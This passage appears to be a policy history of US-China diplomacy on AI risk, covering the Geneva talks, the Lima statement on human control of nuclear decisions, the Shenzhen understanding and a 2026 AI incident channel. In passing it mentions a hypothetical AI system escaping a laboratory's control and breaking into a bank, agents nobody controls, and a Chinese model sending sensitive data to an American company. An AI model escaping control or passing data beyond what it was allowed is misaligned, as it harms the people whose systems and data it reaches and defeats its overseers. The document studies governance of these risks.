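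Analysts outside government made more modest claims for the talks at the time. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) describes the delegates as mid-level officials and expectations as low, but treats the meeting as a precedent for later talks that could reduce miscommunication. Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, cite experts who saw the talks as a new way for the two countries to learn from each other's regulation. Scholars in *Global Times* also welcomed the talks but blamed Washington's technology restrictions for holding cooperation back. Geopolitechs called the event "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but argued that a calm discussion was itself a success when relations were so tense.

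By contrast, Singer writes that Geneva failed to deliver meaningful progress because the two governments wanted to discuss different things. Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official, was sceptical for another reason. "It's not about the meeting", she says in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024). She judged success by whether the United States and its allies innovated faster and so set the standards for AI, a test that no dialogue on safety could have met.

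*Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) is a history that draws on interviews with 33 former officials. Its short section on AI safety credits the administration with the Lima statement but does not mention Geneva. Former officials usually have good reason to list their achievements, so it seems few of those interviewed thought of Geneva as one.

Even Sullivan does not claim that the meeting produced a result, so the two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. They disagree about whether a first meeting was valuable even without an immediate result, which depends on what it led to. The most obvious possible outcome is the Lima statement, though Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it had begun before the Geneva meeting. The meeting may have helped by letting the Americans hear China's objections in person, but nobody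 involved has publicly credited it with more than that. The best test of the dialogue itself was whether the officials would meet again.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments found it easier to agree at the UN General Assembly in New York. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted without a vote a US-drafted resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which China co-sponsored, as Radio Free Asia noted. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping countries, especially developing ones, build their AI capacity. That resolution also passed without a vote.

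The March resolution helps explain some of the American wording at Geneva. The American readout took two phrases from the resolution's title, describing AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and its benefits for sustainable development. China had endorsed that language two months earlier, so the Americans were partly repeating common ground. The Chinese resolution fit Beijing's argument that the UN should lead and that developing countries should share in the benefits.

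Supporting these texts committed neither government to much. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, the March one leaves out military AI, and neither resolution sets up a way for Washington and Beijing to contact each other. Still, they show that the two governments could agree on AI despite their hostility when the wording was general and neither had to give anything up.

### The second round

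Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and another round of AI talks was one of the subjects. Their governments again described the result differently. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides "agreed" on a second round of governmental talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions no such agreement, but lists AI safety and risk among the Woodside commitments on which the two men discussed progress and next steps.

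Sullivan came closer to the Chinese version the next day, when he told reporters that he and his hosts had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks". A Chinese journalist then asked him what the administration wanted to achieve with China before leaving office in January. According to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan named progress against illicit drugs, deeper military communication that Biden could hand to his successor, and managing risks such as Taiwan and the South China Sea, but did not mention AI.

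In a single sentence, the Chinese readout promised both a second round of AI talks and a video call between theatre commanders. The US readout said the call would happen "in the near future", and Sullivan presented it as a concrete result of his trip. The commanders spoke in September, according to Chivvis and Hsia. Neither government announced a date, place or agenda for the AI talks. At the end of September, the Chinese scholar Peng (2024) was still citing the August agreement in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI* and called the Geneva talks a good beginning.

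The second round never took place under Biden. In September 2026, Kimmel wrote that two years had passed since the governments' last dialogue on AI safety, and a column in Jewish World Review described a "two-year halt" in official engagement. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for a revival of the official dialogue at Davos in January 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

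A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. By the time Trump took office on 20 January 2025, little was left of them. Sullivan says he told the incoming team during the transition that they should pick up the dialogue, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

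## The statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva AI talks and with no second round scheduled. In 90 minutes that also covered drugs, Taiwan, Ukraine and export controls, they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made that statement before, according to WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). By one American account, Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen two years later, covering major military operations of any kind. No written statement from the Shenzhen talks mentions it.

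### The Lima wording

The White House readout has three sentences on AI. In the first, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve safety and international cooperation, and "promote AI for good for all". In the second, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the third, they stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The third sentence prohibits nothing and implies that both militaries will keep developing the technology.

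The Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), echoed the American point about nuclear weapons, as Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* reported. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the Chinese line came in the last sentence of the main body and thought this placement might reflect reluctance. The placement is weak evidence, since the American readout also mentions AI well down the page, after drugs and military contacts.

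The two governments issued no joint document at Lima. Each published its own readout, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both. The Lima readouts are still firmer evidence of agreement than the Woodside readouts, which described the planned AI talks in different terms. At Lima both sides published the same commitment, and Sullivan told reporters that the American text would present it as an agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry also listed the "common understandings" that the presidents had reached.

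Like the Woodside readouts, the Lima texts are unsigned and not legally binding. Either side could abandon the Lima statement without telling anyone, whereas a government that leaves a treaty normally has to announce it. When asked whether Trump would carry out the AI agreement, Sullivan said the Biden team had no assurances of any kind, according to the White House transcript.

Nobody verifies the statement, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but to confirm human control, inspectors would have to study launch procedures and software that both countries guard very closely. Either country could also change the software soon after an inspection.

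### How Beijing came to agree

The idea came from the United States and its allies Britain and France. In 2022 the three countries told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Washington then tried to get China to match it. Before Woodside, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to talk to China about limiting AI in nuclear command and control. The summit produced no agreement on this. In May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, the State Department official Paul Dean said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. That October Biden issued a national security memorandum that, in the words of GZERO Media's *China says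 no to AI-powered nukes*, prohibited using AI to "skirt existing protocols" for launching nuclear weapons.

China did not agree to a statement on human control until Lima. A reporter there told Sullivan that China had refused, weeks or months earlier, to sign a text from Seoul that the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether and how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese. When another reporter pressed him, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

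Beijing seems to have hesitated because it did not want to discuss nuclear weapons with Washington at all. GZERO Media describes months of resistance to any nuclear arms talks, and in July 2024 Beijing suspended the existing arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has the smaller arsenal, with more than 600 warheads according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), so it has reason to fear that any conversation about nuclear weapons will end in a demand for limits while it is still catching up. A wish to hand launch decisions to a machine is an unlikely reason for the hesitation, since *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a magazine article, reports that Chinese expert discussions and papers showed no rush to apply AI in this area.

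The Lima sentence avoids that problem because it does not affect how many weapons anyone owns. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from nuclear risk reduction, which covers the practices that help governments avoid mistakes and miscalculation. Framing the subject as AI safety may have made it easier for Xi to accept. The timing may have helped too, because Xi told Biden in the same meeting that he wanted a smooth transition to Trump, and a statement on human control was an easy way to look responsible. Neither government has confirmed these explanations.

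### What the sentence covers

The nuclear sentence is in the AI paragraph, and Sullivan described it as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine, but it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Read literally, it would also forbid an automatic launch system that uses no AI.

The word "maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither side had to change anything. The wording does not specify which human, so a submarine captain who fired without orders would satisfy it, as would a president with four minutes to decide and only one option on the screen. The American readout does not define "control".

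The Lima statement's biggest limit is that it covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France also covered the actions that inform that decision and those that carry it out, so it requires a government to keep people involved in assessing a missile warning. Washington may have asked Beijing for the longer version and settled for the shorter one. The Lima statement did not end the American commitment of 2022, but China has made no such promise about warning and assessment.

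Early warning is therefore the most serious omission. Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, radars pick up objects in flight, and software has to work out whether the signals come from missiles. Both countries could use AI to do this faster and to combine more sources. A missile takes about half an hour to cross the Pacific, so speed is attractive, but a faster warning also encourages a faster response. Panellists at the Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference, warned in September 2026 that AI had dangerously shortened the time governments and militaries have for decisions (Chu, 2026, *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*).

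The Lima sentence also permits software to choose the targets. Suppose a president decides to retaliate and approves an AI system's plan to strike forty sites. He has made the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is all the statement calls for. If one of the sites is a command bunker next to a city, the strike may kill the people who could order a ceasefire, making the war much harder to stop.

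AI advice to commanders raises a similar problem, which already exists in conventional war. According to the South China Morning Post, American forces used AI more extensively in the war with Iran than in any previous conflict, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses data from many sources and recommends operations. An officer can reject a recommendation, but if he has only a few minutes and no independent way to check it, he will probably accept it. Humans can therefore keep formal control while contributing little to the decisions.

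Finally, conventional weapons can threaten a nuclear force. Undersea drones that could follow a missile submarine for weeks, or conventional missiles with software good at finding mobile launchers, might let one side destroy part of the other's deterrent without a nuclear explosion. The other government might then fear losing the rest and decide to fire its remaining nuclear weapons while it still could. A human would make that decision too, and the attacker would have complied with the Lima sentence even if a machine had picked every target.

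### A false alarm with a human in charge

In a hypothetical standoff near Taiwan, an American warning system that uses AI to merge satellite and radar data reports with very high confidence that five missiles have left Chinese territory. The satellites have actually detected sunlight reflecting off high cloud.

The officers on duty look for a second source. This is harder than it used to be because the system has already combined the sources, so apparent confirmation from the radars may only be the same mistaken judgement shown again. They brief the president, who has perhaps ten minutes. He knows that Chinese forces are on alert and that his own missiles may be the target. He asks whether the system has ever been wrong, hears that it performed very well in testing, and gives the order.

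Suppose a US president starts a nuclear war in response to Chinese missiles that do not exist. Washington would still have kept to what Biden affirmed, because a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule covers only who decides, so it would not have corrected the president's bad information or provided a quick way to check it with Beijing, the one government that knew the truth.

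A phone call might have helped, but a bare denial would prove little, because China would deny the launch whether or not it had fired. A Chinese officer could be more convincing by explaining what else might have caused the signal, such as a space launch that morning, or by pointing to something the Americans could check with their own sensors. This would require a secure link, someone on duty to answer, and some prior agreement about what information to send. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to notify each other of unidentified objects on their warning systems, but Washington and Beijing have published no equivalent. Chinese leaders have also let calls go unanswered in much milder crises.

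Keeping a person involved can still prevent a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles, judged it to be false and reported it as a malfunction. He was right, and the probable cause was sunlight on high cloud. People often cite his case as the reason to keep humans in the loop. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his job was to assess the computer's warnings before they reached anyone who did. The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow either government to replace an officer in his role with software.

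### A first step, or a free one?

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere" and that human control was a simple principle to start from. He said the two governments could now build on it, both in reducing nuclear risk and in AI safety. He conceded that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. His concern was that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field.

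The opposing view rests on that same concession. If neither government meant to automate the decision, neither gave anything up. Specialists had expected agreement to be easy well before Lima. One told Breaking Defense in 2023 that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that nobody wants AI-controlled nuclear weapons. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in *Artificial intelligence*, called an agreement on the subject "pretty low-hanging fruit". Both men meant this as a reason to try, but their remarks can also support the sceptical view. China already had the American promise of 2022, and on that view Washington gained only a promise it could not verify, about something China was not planning to do.

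The statement did not require China's forces to change any procedure, but securing it took more than a year, by Sullivan's later account. Beijing seems to have been resisting nuclear talks with Washington, whatever their content. China therefore made a diplomatic concession in Lima when it accepted an American proposal on nuclear weapons after months of declining to discuss them.

A better argument for the statement is that rules are easiest to agree before anyone wants to break them. Warning times may shrink, and AI may become better than officers at assessing an attack. Some planner will then propose automating more of the response, and a colleague who objects can point to what the president affirmed in public. It is doubtful that this would matter much in a secret programme or in a system as closed as China's. It would matter somewhat in Washington, where Congress and the press would at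 least ask about it.

But a reassuring statement can make people think they have solved a problem. In their headlines, GZERO Media reported that China had said no to "AI-powered nukes", and Dawn referred to "no AI control over nuclear weapons". Both headlines go well beyond the statement, which permits AI in warning, targeting and advice.

The statement's value as a first step depends mostly on whether further steps followed. Sullivan avoided predicting any. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2026) was still urging Trump to reaffirm human control and proposing that working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations. It noted that China had raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but that no discussions had followed. Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that the leaders might move towards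 more detailed talks on the 2024 understanding. As late as September, Chu described the two countries as divided over how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026 at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. His remarks are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent called AI "SI", or super intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI and does not mean AI beyond human ability.

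The Shenzhen records differ from the Lima statement, and from each other, in what they cover and in who stands behind them.

| Record | Role for humans | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's readout |
| Bessent's account, 2026 | Involvement | Military decisions, above all "major" actions | Television interview |
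| Xi's remarks to Trump, 2026 | Control | AI in general | Chinese account |
| US-Russia-China declaration, 2026 | None stated | Nuclear war and nuclear risks | Joint text |

Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone's decision to target a single truck. In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and he later said that neither side should launch a major operation without a human being involved. The second and third versions are much narrower. They are also more plausible, because neither military is likely to have promised to involve a person in every decision its drones make.

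Nobody has defined "major". Sinking a destroyer would surely count, but jamming a satellite or sending fifty drones around a disputed reef might not, and a crisis is more likely to begin that way. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". If an officer orders a swarm of armed drones into an area and the drones choose their own targets for the rest of the day, a human was involved in launching the operation, so both sides have kept the agreement in Bessent's last version. If Beijing also came to Shenzhen with the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon that Breaking Defense described in 2023, which excludes nearly all drones, the two presidents may have agreed to different things.

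According to the report, which gives no details, Bessent also mentioned safeguards other than human involvement. He argued that competition over AI had no bearing on the agreement, but said in the same interview that American laboratories must stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

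In China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is Xi's own appeal, which does not mention armed forces, and the account gives no sign that Trump agreed to it. The account does record things the two sides agreed on, including an action plan for the relationship, but it does not list AI among them.

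People who attended the Geneva talks in 2024 said Chinese officials had treated the danger of AI escaping human control as academic. Two and a half years later, Xi raised human control with Trump. His words may be only a slogan, and they commit China to nothing in particular, but Chinese diplomats can no longer easily dismiss the subject as an American preoccupation.

Trump, by contrast, publicly warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it did not describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

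The evidence does not show why the military understanding is missing from the written record. Bessent may have turned a friendly exchange into an agreement when he described it on television. The presidents may instead have agreed before their staffs had any wording ready, or Beijing may not have wanted to publish anything about its armed forces. In any case, an unwritten understanding is less useful than the Lima statement, because a Chinese general who has seen only Xinhua's account has no reason to know that it exists. Neither government has explained how the understanding relates to the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up in September, as Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported.

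### The three-power declaration

On the same day, Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a short joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three of its four points are about reforming the United Nations, producing more refined fuel, and keeping international courts from abusing their jurisdiction. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announce a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The leaders do not mention AI in the text.

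Croucher notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in Geneva in 1985, and the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. Croucher takes this as a reason to expect little from the declaration. The same caution applies to the Lima statement, because a leader can affirm either principle without changing his plans.

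The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence. It is a single text that all the leaders approved, unlike the 2024 readouts, and human control would have fitted easily into its fourth point. Russia may have objected to the sentence, or nobody may have proposed it. The omission does not cancel what Biden and Xi affirmed, but Trump passed up a chance to adopt the commitment in a text that Xi also approved.

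Croucher points out that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, and contrasts it with the 1987 agreement on nuclear risk reduction centres. The need for it is greater than a year ago, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. AI in early warning would count as a nuclear risk, and the experts CNAS wanted to convene could discuss it in the dialogue. But American and Chinese officials would then have to discuss the weaknesses of their warning systems in front of the Russians, which neither side has much reason to want.

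## How the talks resumed in 2026 and an incident channel was agreed

The American and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risks in 2025, according to AI Safety in China. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, for the first time since Trump returned to office. China suggested cooperating on AI there, but the suggestion produced no results.

The new administration remained lukewarm about the AI safety dialogue, although many people had expected it to restart the talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments still discussed AI, but mostly as a trade issue, arguing over which chips China could buy and how much computing power it could use. If an American laboratory had lost control of an AI system that winter and the system had broken into a Chinese bank, the American officials who had most recently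 discussed AI with Beijing would have been those who negotiated about chips.

### Mythos and the return of the subject

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic, an American AI company, introduced its Mythos model. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led the two sides to quietly explore reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing in May. Sullivan, who had found Trump's team uninterested during the transition, said in the same article that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

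The alarm was about cyberattacks. Just before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Mythos and other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found software security flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Models that find flaws quickly can help maintainers repair them, but they can also help attackers who find them first to target every organisation that runs the same program. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, warned that AI could be used to attack American banks at scale and urged the financial industry to prepare.

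Carnegie expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. This gave Washington a practical reason to talk to Beijing, because American officials could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to be careful about who used their models but had no such influence over Chinese companies.

The evidence that Mythos changed minds is stronger for Washington than for Beijing. China had already proposed AI as a subject in Busan, months before Mythos appeared, so it did not need the model as a reason to talk. The claim that Chinese leaders were alarmed rests mainly on the newspaper's sources and on what Bessent said later. China's public statements in May mention neither Mythos nor cyberattacks. Mythos probably mattered most because it made the Trump administration willing to accept the talks China had already offered.

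### The Beijing summit in May

According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side. The next day a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the report and who would lead for China, and the ministry replied that it had no information. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* still described the exchange as significant, because AI safety had not clearly been part of public dealings between the two governments since Geneva.

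Neither government seems to have explained why the Treasury should lead. Bessent was worried about banks, which are his department's business, and he was also conducting the trade negotiations with China. Giving him the AI talks let Washington use meetings already taking place. It also moved the subject away from the White House and State Department staff who had led the American delegation in Geneva.

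Trump was in China from 13 to 15 May. During the trip, Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from "non-state actors", such as criminal or terrorist groups. He said China was substantially behind the United States but had a very advanced AI industry.

Trump was less definite. When Fox News asked him whether he and Xi had agreed on any AI guardrails, he said they had talked about it. He said it was hard to propose guardrails to a country you were competing with, then added that "we want to have some guardrails". He spent much of the rest of his answer saying how far ahead American companies were.

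Beijing made the first formal announcement. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, told reporters in reply to a question that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had announced nothing when Geopolitechs wrote about the agreement, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in their interviews.

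Bessent and Guo gave the talks different purposes. Bessent wanted to keep dangerous models away from people who might misuse them. Guo said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, so that it contributed to human progress and the welfare of the international community. A dialogue could cover both, but the Geneva talks had already shown the risk of each delegation bringing its own subject. Neither man announced an emergency line, though officials had explored one before the trip.

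AI Safety in China reported that Bessent nevertheless ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment. AI had ranked much lower at Woodside, where American officials put fentanyl first.

### The wait until September

Preparations continued for four months after the summit, with little public sign of progress. On 21 July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet in September, before Xi's planned visit to Washington on the 24th. They had not yet set a date. The talks would be the first on AI under Trump.

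Kimmel, the former American diplomat, said there were still few details as the visit approached. He also noted that an article in Chinese state media had accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chinese officials had made much the same complaint in Geneva, and announcing a new dialogue had evidently not resolved it.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University, was also impatient for talks. She found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents advanced systems were causing (Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). She welcomed the May decision and argued that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while competing. Xiao does not speak for the government,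 but her article is better evidence of Chinese concern about AI incidents than an American official's account.

In September the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agentic systems, which can carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. They also planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

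### The New York consultations

The talks took place on 20 and 21 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, though the bank took no part in them. It lent the rooms because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close much of the area (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, on the Sunday. Their teams continued on the Monday. All four men work mainly on the economy. Bessent and He Lifeng ranked far above the officials who had gone to Geneva, so they could take a proposal directly to their presidents. But the same talks now covered both AI and tariffs, so a dispute over tariffs could delay progress on AI.

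Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, and described the proposal as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. He later told Axios that the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls and non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological threats (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

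Uncontrolled agents are close to the subject that Chinese delegates in Geneva had treated as academic. There is little public evidence of how He and Li responded. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua's readout described candid and constructive exchanges and listed AI next to trade and investment, but did not mention the American proposal. When Stanciuc wrote on the Monday, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

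Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips or the equipment to make them, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The Americans had taken the same position before Geneva, but the Chinese delegates raised the controls there anyway. This time, Beijing agreed within the week to the channel Washington wanted, without any public US concession on chips.

The two sides also agreed to meet again about AI but did not set a date, a place or a format.

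### The two texts from Washington

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House. Just before 11.30 pm Washington time on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included both an AI dialogue and an incident channel. A few hours earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit.

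China published its own list the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items. The table compares that item with the American wording that Yonhap quoted.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Term for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
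| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" |

The sentences otherwise match almost word for word, so officials must have negotiated them together. This was an advance on Woodside, after which the two governments gave differing accounts. Both now published the same commitment to a channel, although again in separate texts.

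Both versions say only that the two countries agreed to establish the channel, and neither gives a date for doing so. The wording differs only on the dialogue, which the Americans described as already established and the Chinese as still to be set up.

Both texts use the word "next", which implies that an exchange had already taken place, probably at the New York consultations. A Xinhua report carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had called the AI part of those meetings "dialogues" while describing the whole event as consultations on economic and trade issues. If New York was the first session, the new dialogue began as one subject in a trade negotiation.

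The difference between "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one is small. A meeting on 20 October would have satisfied only the American wording, and a strict reader could take "by November" to mean before the month began. The two drafting teams probably did not check the preposition. Neither text specifies whether the presidents or their officials would hold the exchange. Yonhap thought the wording appeared to mean Trump and Xi's meeting at the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

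Washington, at least, chose "SI" over "AI" deliberately. Trump says the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and he wants all American documents to use the new term. The White House said the two leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Xi may have told Trump he did not object to the American term, and the White House may then have reported this as an agreement. Either way, the Chinese text makes clear that the channel is for incidents with AI in general.

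Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He had accepted a way of telling China about accidents while resisting new rules that might prevent them. The two positions are largely compatible, because a notification places no burden on an American company until something goes wrong, while a safety rule applies to every model it builds.

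The public terms of the AI channel were one sentence long, while the 1963 memorandum on the Moscow line had set out how that line would work. It was therefore premature to compare the channel to the red telephone of the Cold War, as Berkowitz noted some people did. ABC News reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs but analysts considered the small steps worthwhile. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable, so that it did not depend only on the two leaders.

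### The memorandum on military crises

According to a passage after the eight numbered items in the Chinese text, the two militaries agreed that they would conclude, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and on communicating during them. They also agreed to go on working together to find the remains of missing American servicemen in China.

ABC News attributes the memorandum to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, and the summaries of the White House fact sheet by Yonhap and Berkowitz do not mention it. The clearest promise came from Beijing, which is a little surprising, though the memorandum may have been another military concession of the kind Kardon saw at Woodside. The promise was only to conclude the memorandum later, and the text gives no deadline or details of what it would require.

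The Chinese text does not connect the memorandum to the AI channel. The Treasury and China's economic officials were handling AI incidents, while the armed forces were to write the memorandum. If an AI-guided Chinese drone strayed off course and hit an American ship, the American navy would presumably want to use whatever the military memorandum provided, while AI specialists would want to ask through the incident channel whether the software had failed. The published texts do not specify which of the two should carry the message, or whether the people at one would know what the people at the other had been told.

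### Why Beijing accepted

In an interview Axios published on 3 October, Bessent explained China's interest by saying that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open-source models were. Anyone can download and adapt such a model, so its developer cannot withdraw it from a criminal who already has a copy. Bessent said the best Chinese models were 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, had no guardrails and were available anywhere in the world.

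He also mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He said such developments had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology". The incident would have been uncomfortable for Beijing because a Chinese system had passed the data to an American company without any foreign attack.

Bessent's account is plausible, but he was responsible for the talks, and it suited him to describe Chinese models as a danger that Beijing had only just understood. Brown pointed out that China also had a different worry. In September its spy chief had warned that others could use AI for information and "cognitive" warfare against the government and so threaten political stability. A government with that fear might well want to talk about AI risks but have little interest in reporting a runaway agent.

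Beijing also gave up little by agreeing to the channel Bessent wanted as part of a friendly visit. It accepted one sentence that set no deadline for the channel, and the same week it obtained a two-month extension of the trade truce and progress on lower tariffs for about $30 billion worth of its goods. Neither government has said that the items were linked, but the same negotiators dealt with all of them.

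In the October interview, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process to China and thought Beijing would agree, although the White House had announced eight days earlier that the two countries had agreed on a channel. He may have recorded the interview before the summit. Or he may have meant that the governments had agreed to have a channel, but he still had to propose the procedure for using it. In that case, the practical negotiation had not begun by the start of October.

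### Bessent's speech in November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan on 10 November, a week before he left for Shenzhen. He spoke in New York at the gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private organisation. The Treasury released the speech, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises it.

Bessent said that, on Trump's instructions, the United States had begun a dialogue with China on SI to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two countries to share "best practices" on how to test advanced models before companies release them and how to make sure that people's judgement governs the technology. He also expected them to set up a direct channel so that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its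 models.

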